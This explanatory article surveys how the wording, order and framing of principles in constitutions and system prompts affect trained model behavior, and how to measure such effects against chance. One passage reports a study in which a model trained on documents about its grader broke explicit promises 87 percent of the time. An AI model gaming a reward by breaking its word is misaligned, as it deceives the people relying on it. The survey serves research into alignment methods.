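# How sensitive trained model behavior is to the wording of principles

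## What are principles, and how do they reach a model's behavior?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. That skill alone doesn't make it honest or careful about harm, so developers train it further and steer it partly with ordinary written prose. A *principle* is a sentence or passage that sets out how a model should behave or which of two answers is better. A model's principles together form its *constitution*, which some developers call a model specification.

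Constitutions vary a lot in length and style. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used lists of sixteen short instructions. In the company's later document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) kept a small set of firm rules, tried to explain the reasons for them, and left most cases to the model's judgment.

Whoever writes such a text could nearly always have chosen different words. How much that choice affects the model's behavior depends heavily on how the text reaches the model.

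### One sentence, two ways to act

Take a real principle: "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm." Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put this sentence into a test constitution for gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. (The same constitution included a preference for certain cheeses, which is less silly than it sounds. The untrained model has no such preference, so the researchers could easily see whether training had worked.)

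A principle can influence a model's behavior without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers put the principle in the *system prompt*, instructions that come before the conversation and that the model reads each time it answers. Claude's apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the company updates the text from time to time. Those updates don't apply when programmers use Claude through its programming interface.

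The programmer Simon Willison keeps a public history of these system prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, examined the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which has lines as specific as "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'." A new passage on song lyrics appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 received one prompt in October 2025 and another in January 2026, with no new model version in between. Developers can therefore change a prompt quickly and with little effort, and anyone with access to a model can test a rewording in an afternoon. But outsiders can't always see the full text. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, and Willison found that Claude also receives instructions for whichever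 tools are switched on.

The other way is to use the principle only during training. The finished model doesn't read the principle when it answers, so any effect the wording had is in the weights. Testing a different wording means training a second model.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "constitution" for a set of principles used to train a model, along with a method for training on one. The researchers wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had already made so helpful that it would assist with nearly anything.

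The researchers first gave this model a prompt designed to bring out bad behavior. In their example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then instructed the model to identify ways in which its answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. Finally, they gave it a matching instruction to rewrite the answer without such content, and it advised against hacking the wifi. At this stage, a principle is a pair of requests, one to criticize an answer and one to revise it. The researchers had sixteen pairs, drew one at random for each round of critique and revision, and ran four rounds on every prompt.

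For the fine-tuning that followed, they removed the instructions that had produced the revised answers. They paired each original question with its revised answers and trained a fresh model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. There were 182,831 harmful prompts with four revisions each, or about 731,000 revised answers. The principles influenced the new model through these answers, since the text of the principles was not in the fine-tuning data.

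The second half of the method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward answers that score well. To get these scores, Bai and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt and had a separate model, the *AI judge*, decide which was better. The judge received the conversation, one principle, the two answers labeled A and B, and the start of a sentence for stating its choice. One of the principles reads, in full, "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless."

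In the basic version the researchers didn't simply record a letter. They took the probability that the judge gave to each letter and normalized the two:

$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the training target for A is 0.75. If a reworded principle lowers that target to 0.65, the judge still prefers A, so a count of changed verdicts would miss the change in the training data.

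Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reasons in writing before it chooses. Such a judge is usually nearly certain of its answer, so they clamped its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Clamping mostly removes small shifts in confidence, so rewording a principle has much effect only if it changes which answer the judge chooses.

The researchers then used the judgments to train a *preference model*, which learns from many comparisons to score any single answer. Its training data were 182,831 comparisons by the AI judge, all about harmlessness, and 135,296 by people, all about helpfulness. Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as the reward. This is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, because an AI's judgments replace human preference labels, though here they replaced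 only the labels for harmlessness.

As in the critiques, the researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison, from a second list of sixteen. Because the judge saw only one principle at a time, their order could not matter. The judge applied each principle to roughly 11,400 comparisons, so changing one would affect about a sixteenth of the harmlessness labels. The principles overlap a great deal, and several are close to paraphrases of one another. Bai and colleagues judged that mixing them made the preference model more robust than using one for every label, though adding principles did not noticeably raise harmlessness scores in the critique stage. The procedure therefore averaged over wordings to some extent.

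### Later routes into training

Developers have since added other ways to get a constitution into a model, and most of them give the model or the judge much more of the text at once.

*Context distillation* trains the effect of a prompt into the weights so that the prompt itself can go. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where the prompt was a set of fourteen model conversations. They trained the model to lower this quantity:

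$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is other text. The original model's predictions given the prompt are $p_0(X \mid C)$, and the predictions of the model being trained, without the prompt, are $p_\theta(X)$. $D_{KL}$ measures how much these predictions differ and is zero when they match. As training reduces this difference, the model increasingly answers as if the prompt were still there.

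Distillation differs from training a model on the text of the prompt. The researchers illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists occur and doesn't immediately predict 64. By the same logic, training on the words of a constitution teaches a model to produce constitution-like text, while distillation aims to teach it to act like a model that has a constitution in its prompt. The distilled model did almost as well as the prompted one, which people who talked to both preferred about 53 percent of the time.

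*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the general method, in which the "teacher" gets a full set of instructions and the "student" gets a much less detailed prompt. With a constitution, this usually means generating answers with the text in the prompt, then training on those answers without it. Khursheed and colleagues had Claude write questions that one of their rules applied to. Then gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its developer message (the part of that model's prompt meant for a developer's instructions). The researchers kept the answers whose content and reasoning fitted the constitution, and trained the model on them with the developer message removed.

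Developers use principles in training in many ways. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, added a short description of good character to the system prompt while Claude generated answers, then deleted it before training. For another dataset, they had Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. Deliberative alignment, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) summarizes, aims to teach the model to pick out the relevant safety policy and reason from it, without a long policy text in every prompt. *Open Character Training* (2025) uses a method that researchers outside the big companies can run. It turns each of eleven hand-written constitutions into pairs of better and worse answers, and then into texts in which the model reflects on its own character.

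*Synthetic document training* comes earlier in training and looks less like instruction. Another model writes articles, stories and reports that describe the intended character or rules, and the model in training learns from them much as it learned from the web. In a typical setup, described in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers start from a short specification, generate documents of many types for many audiences, and mix them half and half with ordinary training text before the model learns to hold a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught Claude the content of its constitution better than questions and answers covering the same material. They suspect this is because models are used to learning facts from documents. The model is trained on another model's many retellings of a principle, so the original wording may hardly appear unless the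 generator copies it.

The third addition is a judge that scores answers against the whole document. Khursheed and colleagues had a Claude model check each answer against their constitution and used the result directly as the reward, without a preference model. Because this kind of judge sees all the principles at once, their order could now matter, which was not possible in 2022.

Developers often combine these routes. Khursheed and colleagues applied synthetic documents, distillation and the constitution judge to the same model, one after another. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training and has Claude generate many kinds of synthetic training data from it. One edit to such a document enters training at several points, and if the finished model behaves differently, it may be hard to tell which one was responsible.

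### From paraphrase to content

"Changing the wording" can mean very different edits. The table shows seven of them, applied to the sentence about serious harm. Khursheed and colleagues used the reason in the fourth row, and everything else in the rewrites is illustrative.

| Kind of change | "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm" becomes |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase: other words, same meaning | "ChatGPT gives nobody assistance in doing grave damage." |
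| Order: same words, other position | The same sentence, moved from fifth place in the list to first |
| Framing: here a trait in place of an action | "ChatGPT is unwilling to help anyone cause serious harm." |
| Added reasons | The same sentence, "because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI" |
| Number of principles | Two sentences, one against helping to plan serious harm and one against helping to carry it out |
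| Generality | "ChatGPT does what is best for humanity." |
| Content: a different demand | "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause harm." |

The rows run roughly from the smallest change in meaning to the largest, but a model's behavior won't necessarily change in the same order. The order also has little to do with how many words change. The paraphrase replaces most of the sentence but is meant to require the same thing. The last row deletes only one word, yet a model that took the result literally would have to refuse to help someone write a harsh but fair book review.

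The rows overlap. Rewriting the prohibition as a goal, "ChatGPT protects people from serious harm", changes what the rule requires as well as its framing, because the new sentence also calls for action when nobody has asked for help with anything harmful. Adding a reason can do the same. If the stated reason is to protect the reputation of American AI, a model might conclude that the rule doesn't apply when nobody will find out.

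Real comparisons tend to change several things at once. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution that gives no reason for its rules, one in which the rules bind "because this constitution assigns them", and one that derives them from American interests. The rule against harm is fifth in the second constitution and fourth in the third, so its position changes along with its justification. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) set out to test whether a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones, but their judge received one of nine differently worded questions, drawn at random, including "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?"

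## How can an effect of wording be told apart from chance?

Suppose a developer rewords a principle and trains a second model on the new version. The first model gave harmful answers 13 percent of the time, and the second gives them 15 percent of the time. The new wording may have caused the increase, but so may chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and two training runs on the same text produce somewhat different models. The two-point difference is weak evidence of an effect until someone has measured how much the rate varies when the wording stays the same.

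### Counting changed answers

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of judgments or answers that change when the wording changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models compare answers to ten questions under two instructions, one starting "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". Each model judged every question 20 times per instruction. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, a flip rate of 25 percent. The sample is tiny, and the second instruction also added step-by-step directions, so it wasn't a pure paraphrase.

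A low flip rate can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Imagine a judge that checks 100 answers under two wordings and flags five as harmful each time, with only one answer flagged both times. Its verdicts match on 92 answers, which looks stable. But a judge that flagged five answers at random each time would match itself on about 90.5. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

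Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The imaginary judge scores (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is poor.

The same thing happens with real judges. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five language models five wordings of each judging instruction. Yes-or-no verdicts stayed identical across wordings more often than ratings on longer scales (32 percent against 14 percent), but their kappa was lower (0.21 against 0.28). This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two sets of verdicts.

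Some verdicts change without any rewording, partly because of *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Subasic and colleagues ran identical instructions five times, agreement between runs (kappa) was 0.89 at almost zero temperature and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Someone who compared two wordings at the higher temperature, running each only once, would attribute a lot of random variation to the wording.

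To separate the effect of wording from chance, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how often a judge model gives the same judgment under two different wordings, then subtracts how often it does so when the same wording is repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5, rating the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale, gave the same rating 99.8 percent of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2 percent of the time when it was reworded, so rewording lowered its agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

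But the subtraction can understate sensitivity when a model's answers are noisy. When the researchers ran the same model through an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of fifty, its agreement on repeats fell to 68.4 percent and the apparent effect of rewording shrank to 12.4 points. When agreement on repeats is already low, rewording has less room to lower it further. For this reason Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result where agreement on repeats is below 90 percent.

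With more than two wordings, researchers can also report the *spread across paraphrases*, usually the standard deviation or range of an average score. This can differ a lot from the flip rate. If a rewording makes a model refuse ten requests it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse, twenty answers have flipped but the average refusal rate is unchanged.

### Variation between training runs

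For a principle in a system prompt, repeating the questions is enough to measure the noise, and this takes little compute. Training on a principle adds a second source of noise, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. *Seed variation* is the difference between runs that use the same data and settings but different seeds.

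Chance variation between training runs can be larger than the effects a study is trying to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly improved, and they spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, covers only the variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

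Not every behavior varied like this. All three models reasoned in Greek, whatever the seed, while the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Seed variation therefore has to be measured separately for each behavior. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more between three seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Averaging over the seeds gave a clearer pattern.

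Harmful answers vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data, five times per setting, and gave each one 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a model that complied with 73 percent of the requests or one that complied with 82 percent, depending on the seed. (Results also varied when they tested a single model five times.)

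In an invented example, a developer trains five models on wording A of a principle and five on wording B, then measures the percentage of harmful answers from each model.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 12 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Wording B | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

The means differ by 2 points. The variance within each row is 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is

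$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5}{5} + \frac{2.5}{5}} = 1$$

With ten runs, the 95 percent interval extends about 2.3 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from roughly −0.3 to 4.3 points. The developer can't rule out that the wording made no difference, or that it made a difference of 4 points, which would matter a good deal.

Now suppose the developer had only one run of each. A run of 12 for A and 17 for B would suggest that wording B adds 5 points of harm. A run of 15 for A and 13 for B would suggest that B is safer. Of the 25 ways to pair one run of A with one of B, three show a difference of 5 points or more, three show the reverse effect, and only five show the 2-point difference between the means.

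Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for how many runs a comparison needs:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per wording, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The invented example would need about 14 runs per wording. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either.

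Hardly anyone can repeat the training many times, so many results rest on one run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers, of which 24 used a single fixed seed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* mostly used one trained model per condition, because retraining a model costs much more than questioning it many times. One check repeated the later fine-tuning from the same midtrained model, but this leaves out any variation from the midtraining itself. Khursheed and colleagues' comparisons of constitutions also rest on single runs. Putting ten thousand questions to one model measures that model very precisely, but doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

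Some effects are large enough to distinguish from chance with a few runs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers trained a late version of an OpenAI model on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards. The model broke an explicit promise in 87 percent of tests when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs, and in 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. Seed variation of the size that Fraser and colleagues found could not produce a gap that large. But those documents differed in content. A paraphrase will probably have a much smaller effect, and single runs are least useful for detecting small effects.

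### Questions that are sensitive to wording themselves

More training runs don't help much if the test is unstable. Researchers often measure a model's values with a questionnaire, and the model's answers can depend heavily on how the questions are phrased.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The models they tested are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how to check a questionnaire. They first gave ten models the statements and options without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant model picked one of the four answers only about three-quarters of the time. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed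 had avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose.

They then introduced the statements in ten slightly different ways to two models that did comply when ordered, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to zero to keep random word choice out of the comparison. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". The answers weren't arbitrary, since both models always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's chart, but within that quarter each moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the chart.

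Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement changed in the opposite direction. Noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the multiple-choice format seems to have pushed the models toward agreement.

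In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found a similar problem in larger models a year later. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. They compared the resulting shifts with the differences between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reformatting the question often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

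In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking the models to give reasons before rating shifted the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. That second shift is less clearly a fault, because a coach and a manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

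The choice of answer options can even create a finding. In earlier research, Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also got an unequal ranking when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, so the ranking depended on forcing a choice. This doesn't prove that the model has no such preference, because a model trained to avoid ranking lives would pick the neutral answer however it behaved elsewhere.

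People's answers also shift with wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research, including the finding that people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate". They write that genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, hold up under equivalent wordings, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. They wrote this about the human raters whose judgments train models, but the tests seem just as suitable for the models.

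An experiment on principles has to separate the effect of the principle's wording from the effect of the question's wording. Asking the same questions of two models trained on different wordings removes any bias that affects both equally, but not a bias that affects only one. For example, a model trained on a principle about "compassion" might react more strongly to questions containing that word than a model trained on "kindness" would. It could then score higher on a compassion questionnaire without treating people any differently.

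### Is the sensitivity only in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity in such results. Many automatic scorers look for an exact string or compare the probabilities the model gives to each listed answer. If a reworded prompt leads the model to express the same correct answer differently, the scorer marks it wrong.

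To test this, they gave seven models six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they scored the answers both by rigid rules and with a language model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as scorer, the standard deviation was 0.005. On a mathematics benchmark whose rules already recognized equivalent expressions, accuracy was similarly steady under both methods, which fits their explanation.

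This is strong evidence about average accuracy, but individual answers were less steady. In the same study, human graders marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions got the same mark every time, and only 52 percent did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. So at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions, while the averages barely moved. These changes matter more than the average to someone who wants to know whether a model will help with a particular dangerous request.

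The scorer in these experiments also had the correct answer in front of it. A judge that applies a constitution usually has no answer key. Bellibatlu and colleagues took *Flaw or Artifact?* as the motivation for their own study and asked how much sensitivity the judge itself carries. They gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings each, with a small fixed set of permitted answers so that loose phrasing couldn't cause false disagreements. After they subtracted the judges' disagreement on repeats, rewording cost these amounts of agreement:

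| Task | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Saying whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Many of the judges came from the same companies, so their judgments weren't independent evidence. Once the researchers allowed for this, only the coherence and truth tasks showed a loss clearly greater than 2 points, which they had set as the smallest loss worth caring about.

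Their results also partly support Hua and colleagues. When they merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so more than half of it came from using a five-point scale. They had also withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated every judge's disagreement.

Other work from 2026 is also mixed. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option by its best paraphrase. This narrowed the score gaps it studied by 1.5 to 2.5 points on one set of science questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a commonsense benchmark, so phrasing accounted for some of the gaps. *PSF-Med* (2026) compared models that answer questions about medical images and found that flip rates differed elevenfold between models on the same benchmark. Scoring alone seems unlikely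 to produce such a range.

The artifact explanation probably accounts for much of the large swing in older accuracy tests, but it is weaker for value judgments. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, agreement across wordings (measured by kappa) averaged 0.47 to 0.69 when judges checked answers against a reference or evidence, and 0.26 to 0.39 on more subjective tasks. Applying a principle about harm or honesty is usually closer to the subjective tasks.

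### A checklist for a sound experiment

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows a routine from laboratory measurement that suits this problem. Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful answers, to see how large a change the test could detect. A study of reworded principles could be built along the same lines:

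- **Several paraphrases.** A single rewording may contain one odd word that does all the work. People should also check that the versions ask for the same thing.
- **Several seeds per wording.** Two groups of runs on identical text show how much difference appears by chance.
- **A content change as a positive control.** If replacing "serious harm" with "harm" doesn't move the results either, the test is probably too weak to detect a paraphrase.
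- **A smallest effect that matters, chosen in advance.** "No significant difference" can simply mean too little data. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, 36 of the 87 usable results were smaller than the effect that the test could reliably have detected.
- **Behavioral tests, with each question in several phrasings.** Kaplan used six phrasings per question and counted them as one unit, because answers to the same question tend to move together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped questions like these and for comparing two models on the same questions.
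- **Reasoning switched on and off.** One of Kaplan's models seemed unaffected until 90 percent of its training advice was harmful. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

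## How much do a model's answers change when its system prompt is reworded or reordered?

Researchers have studied prompts far more than trained principles because prompts are quick to test. Only some of the experiments use system prompts, while others put the instructions in the user's message or in a file that the model reads. Many also measure performance on ordinary tasks, which is weak evidence about values.

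### Formatting

A classic study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), changed the layout of prompts but not their words, varying capitalization, spacing and punctuation, such as the marks between the label "Passage" and the text after it. It tested ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, using versions of Llama 2 and Falcon. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap, for a mid-sized Llama 2, was 76 points. In a separate run, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

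Layout could even change which model scored higher. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under another about 14 percent of the time. These models are obsolete, though. Sclar and colleagues also scored answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, so some of the spread may be the scoring artifact that Hua and colleagues described.

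Newer models are less sensitive to a prompt's layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on writing short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. Each set of rules came in four layouts: plain text, flowing prose, a table, and markdown, a simple markup for headings and bullet points. In 25 of 30 comparisons between markdown and plain text, the share of rules a model obeyed differed by about 2 percentage points or less, and neither layout was reliably better. The clearest difference was in an open model, Qwen 35B, which scored 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 rules.

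Gemini Flash was an exception. With 80 rules, its compliance rate was 10.7 points lower when the rules were written as prose than as plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the failed answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results, so an average over all five would have hidden Gemini Flash's drop.

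Layout can also matter when a prompt is very long. In a second experiment, Eliav asked models for facts from a long description of an invented universe. Up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), every model answered almost every question correctly with every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38 percent of the questions correctly from plain text and 82 to 87 percent from the other layouts.

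### Paraphrases

It's easy to change a prompt's layout without changing its meaning, but much harder to change its wording, as an experiment on current models shows. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature, and three AI judges counted how many of ten biological features differed in kind from those of Earth animals. For instance, a creature that rolls differs in kind, while one with six legs doesn't. The researchers then repeated the test with five rewordings of the request, placed in the user's message. The averages in the last column come from the paper's scores for all ten models.

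| Start of the request | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet" (original) | 4.26 | 3.07 | 4.56 | 4.10 |
| "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" | 3.80 | 2.53 | 5.60 | 4.28 |
| "Envision a creature found on an alien world" | 3.93 | 4.27 | 5.10 | 4.34 |
| "Think of a creature that comes from an alien planet" | 3.97 | 2.13 | 5.17 | 4.55 |
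| "Imagine a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | 4.50 | 5.07 | 6.97 | 5.50 |
| "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" | 6.57 | 4.10 | 7.80 | 6.48 |

The three rewordings that kept the word "creature" moved the average by less than half a point. The two that replaced it with "living being" or "organism" raised the average by 1.4 and 2.4 points, and they raised the score of every single model. This makes sense, because a fungus is an organism but few people would call it a creature. Those two rewordings probably changed the content of the request as well as its style. (Both also say "a planet other than Earth", so the experiment can't pin the effect on one word.)

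Individual models' scores changed more than the averages did. Under the wording that begins "Think of a creature", Mistral Large 4 rose from 5.16 to 7.97 while GPT-6 Astra fell from 3.07 to 2.13. Some of this is noise, since each model wrote only ten descriptions per rewording. Even so, only one of the 15 pairs of wordings met the researchers' preset standard for stability, which required similar scores and a nearly identical ranking of the models.

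*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts rewordings of task prompts into 26 kinds of linguistic change. Vocabulary changes gave the largest median improvement, at only 1.26 percent. But the effects varied by model. Changing the forms of words improved the summaries of Cohere's older Command R+ model by 23.6 percent and worsened those of the much smaller Llama 3 8B by 16.4 percent. So wording tuned for one model may have no effect on another model's results or may make them worse.

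Paraphrasing a principle can also change its meaning by accident. "Grave damage" is close in meaning to "serious harm", but "damage" suggests broken property more than injured people. A model that answers differently after this substitution may be correctly interpreting the new wording.

### Order, number and conflict

In a long system prompt, the order of the rules may also matter. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. However, compliance for Claude and Gemini rose sharply at the nineteenth rule and dropped abruptly at the twentieth. A general tendency to follow later rules better wouldn't produce that pattern, but the particular rules in those positions may have.

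McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no clear effect of position in a more realistic setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session. McMillan used this file to tell Claude Code to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked", and moved the instruction between five positions in a 250-line file, from the second line to the last. In other sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, spread the instructions over several files, or added a second file that forbade comments inside functions.

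Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of these changes had a detectable effect. Compliance depended much more on the task, and differed by 26 points between two of the coding tasks. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by about 5.6 percent for each additional function the agent wrote.

This null result is useful because the study was large enough for a 99 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect of position. But the rule was very easy to follow, since it applied to every function and took no judgment, unlike a principle about serious harm. The contradiction was also lopsided, because McMillan justified the comment as a requirement of an internal audit, while the opposing instruction was a general point of style. Claude may have treated the comment as an exception.

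Models seem to do worse when conflicting instructions are more evenly matched. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, describes studies in which models resolved such conflicts with only moderate accuracy and sometimes followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one. Some of the reviewed studies also found that answers were less stable when prompts contained more guidelines or presented them in a different order. Constitutions can hardly avoid such conflicts, since helpfulness and caution often call for different responses.

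Models are much less likely to obey every rule in a prompt when there are more rules. In Eliav's essays, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule 94 percent of the time with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20 and 24 percent with 40. With 80 rules it never did, and no model did so more than 2 percent of the time. Much of this drop happens because the chances of breaking a rule add up. A model that independently obeys each rule 95 percent of the time will obey all of 10 rules in 60 percent of essays, but all of 80 rules in fewer than 2 percent. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that the rate of compliance with individual rules also dropped for nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 rules.

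Eliav also moved the block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules obeyed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. For four of the five models, placement mattered more than the choice between markdown and plain text.

### Changes of content

Models usually behave differently when a system prompt asks them to, though less often than its writer might hope. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, or asking about unclear ones. Each priority had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. The researchers pooled the wordings, so their results cover the effects of content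 and detail but not of paraphrasing.

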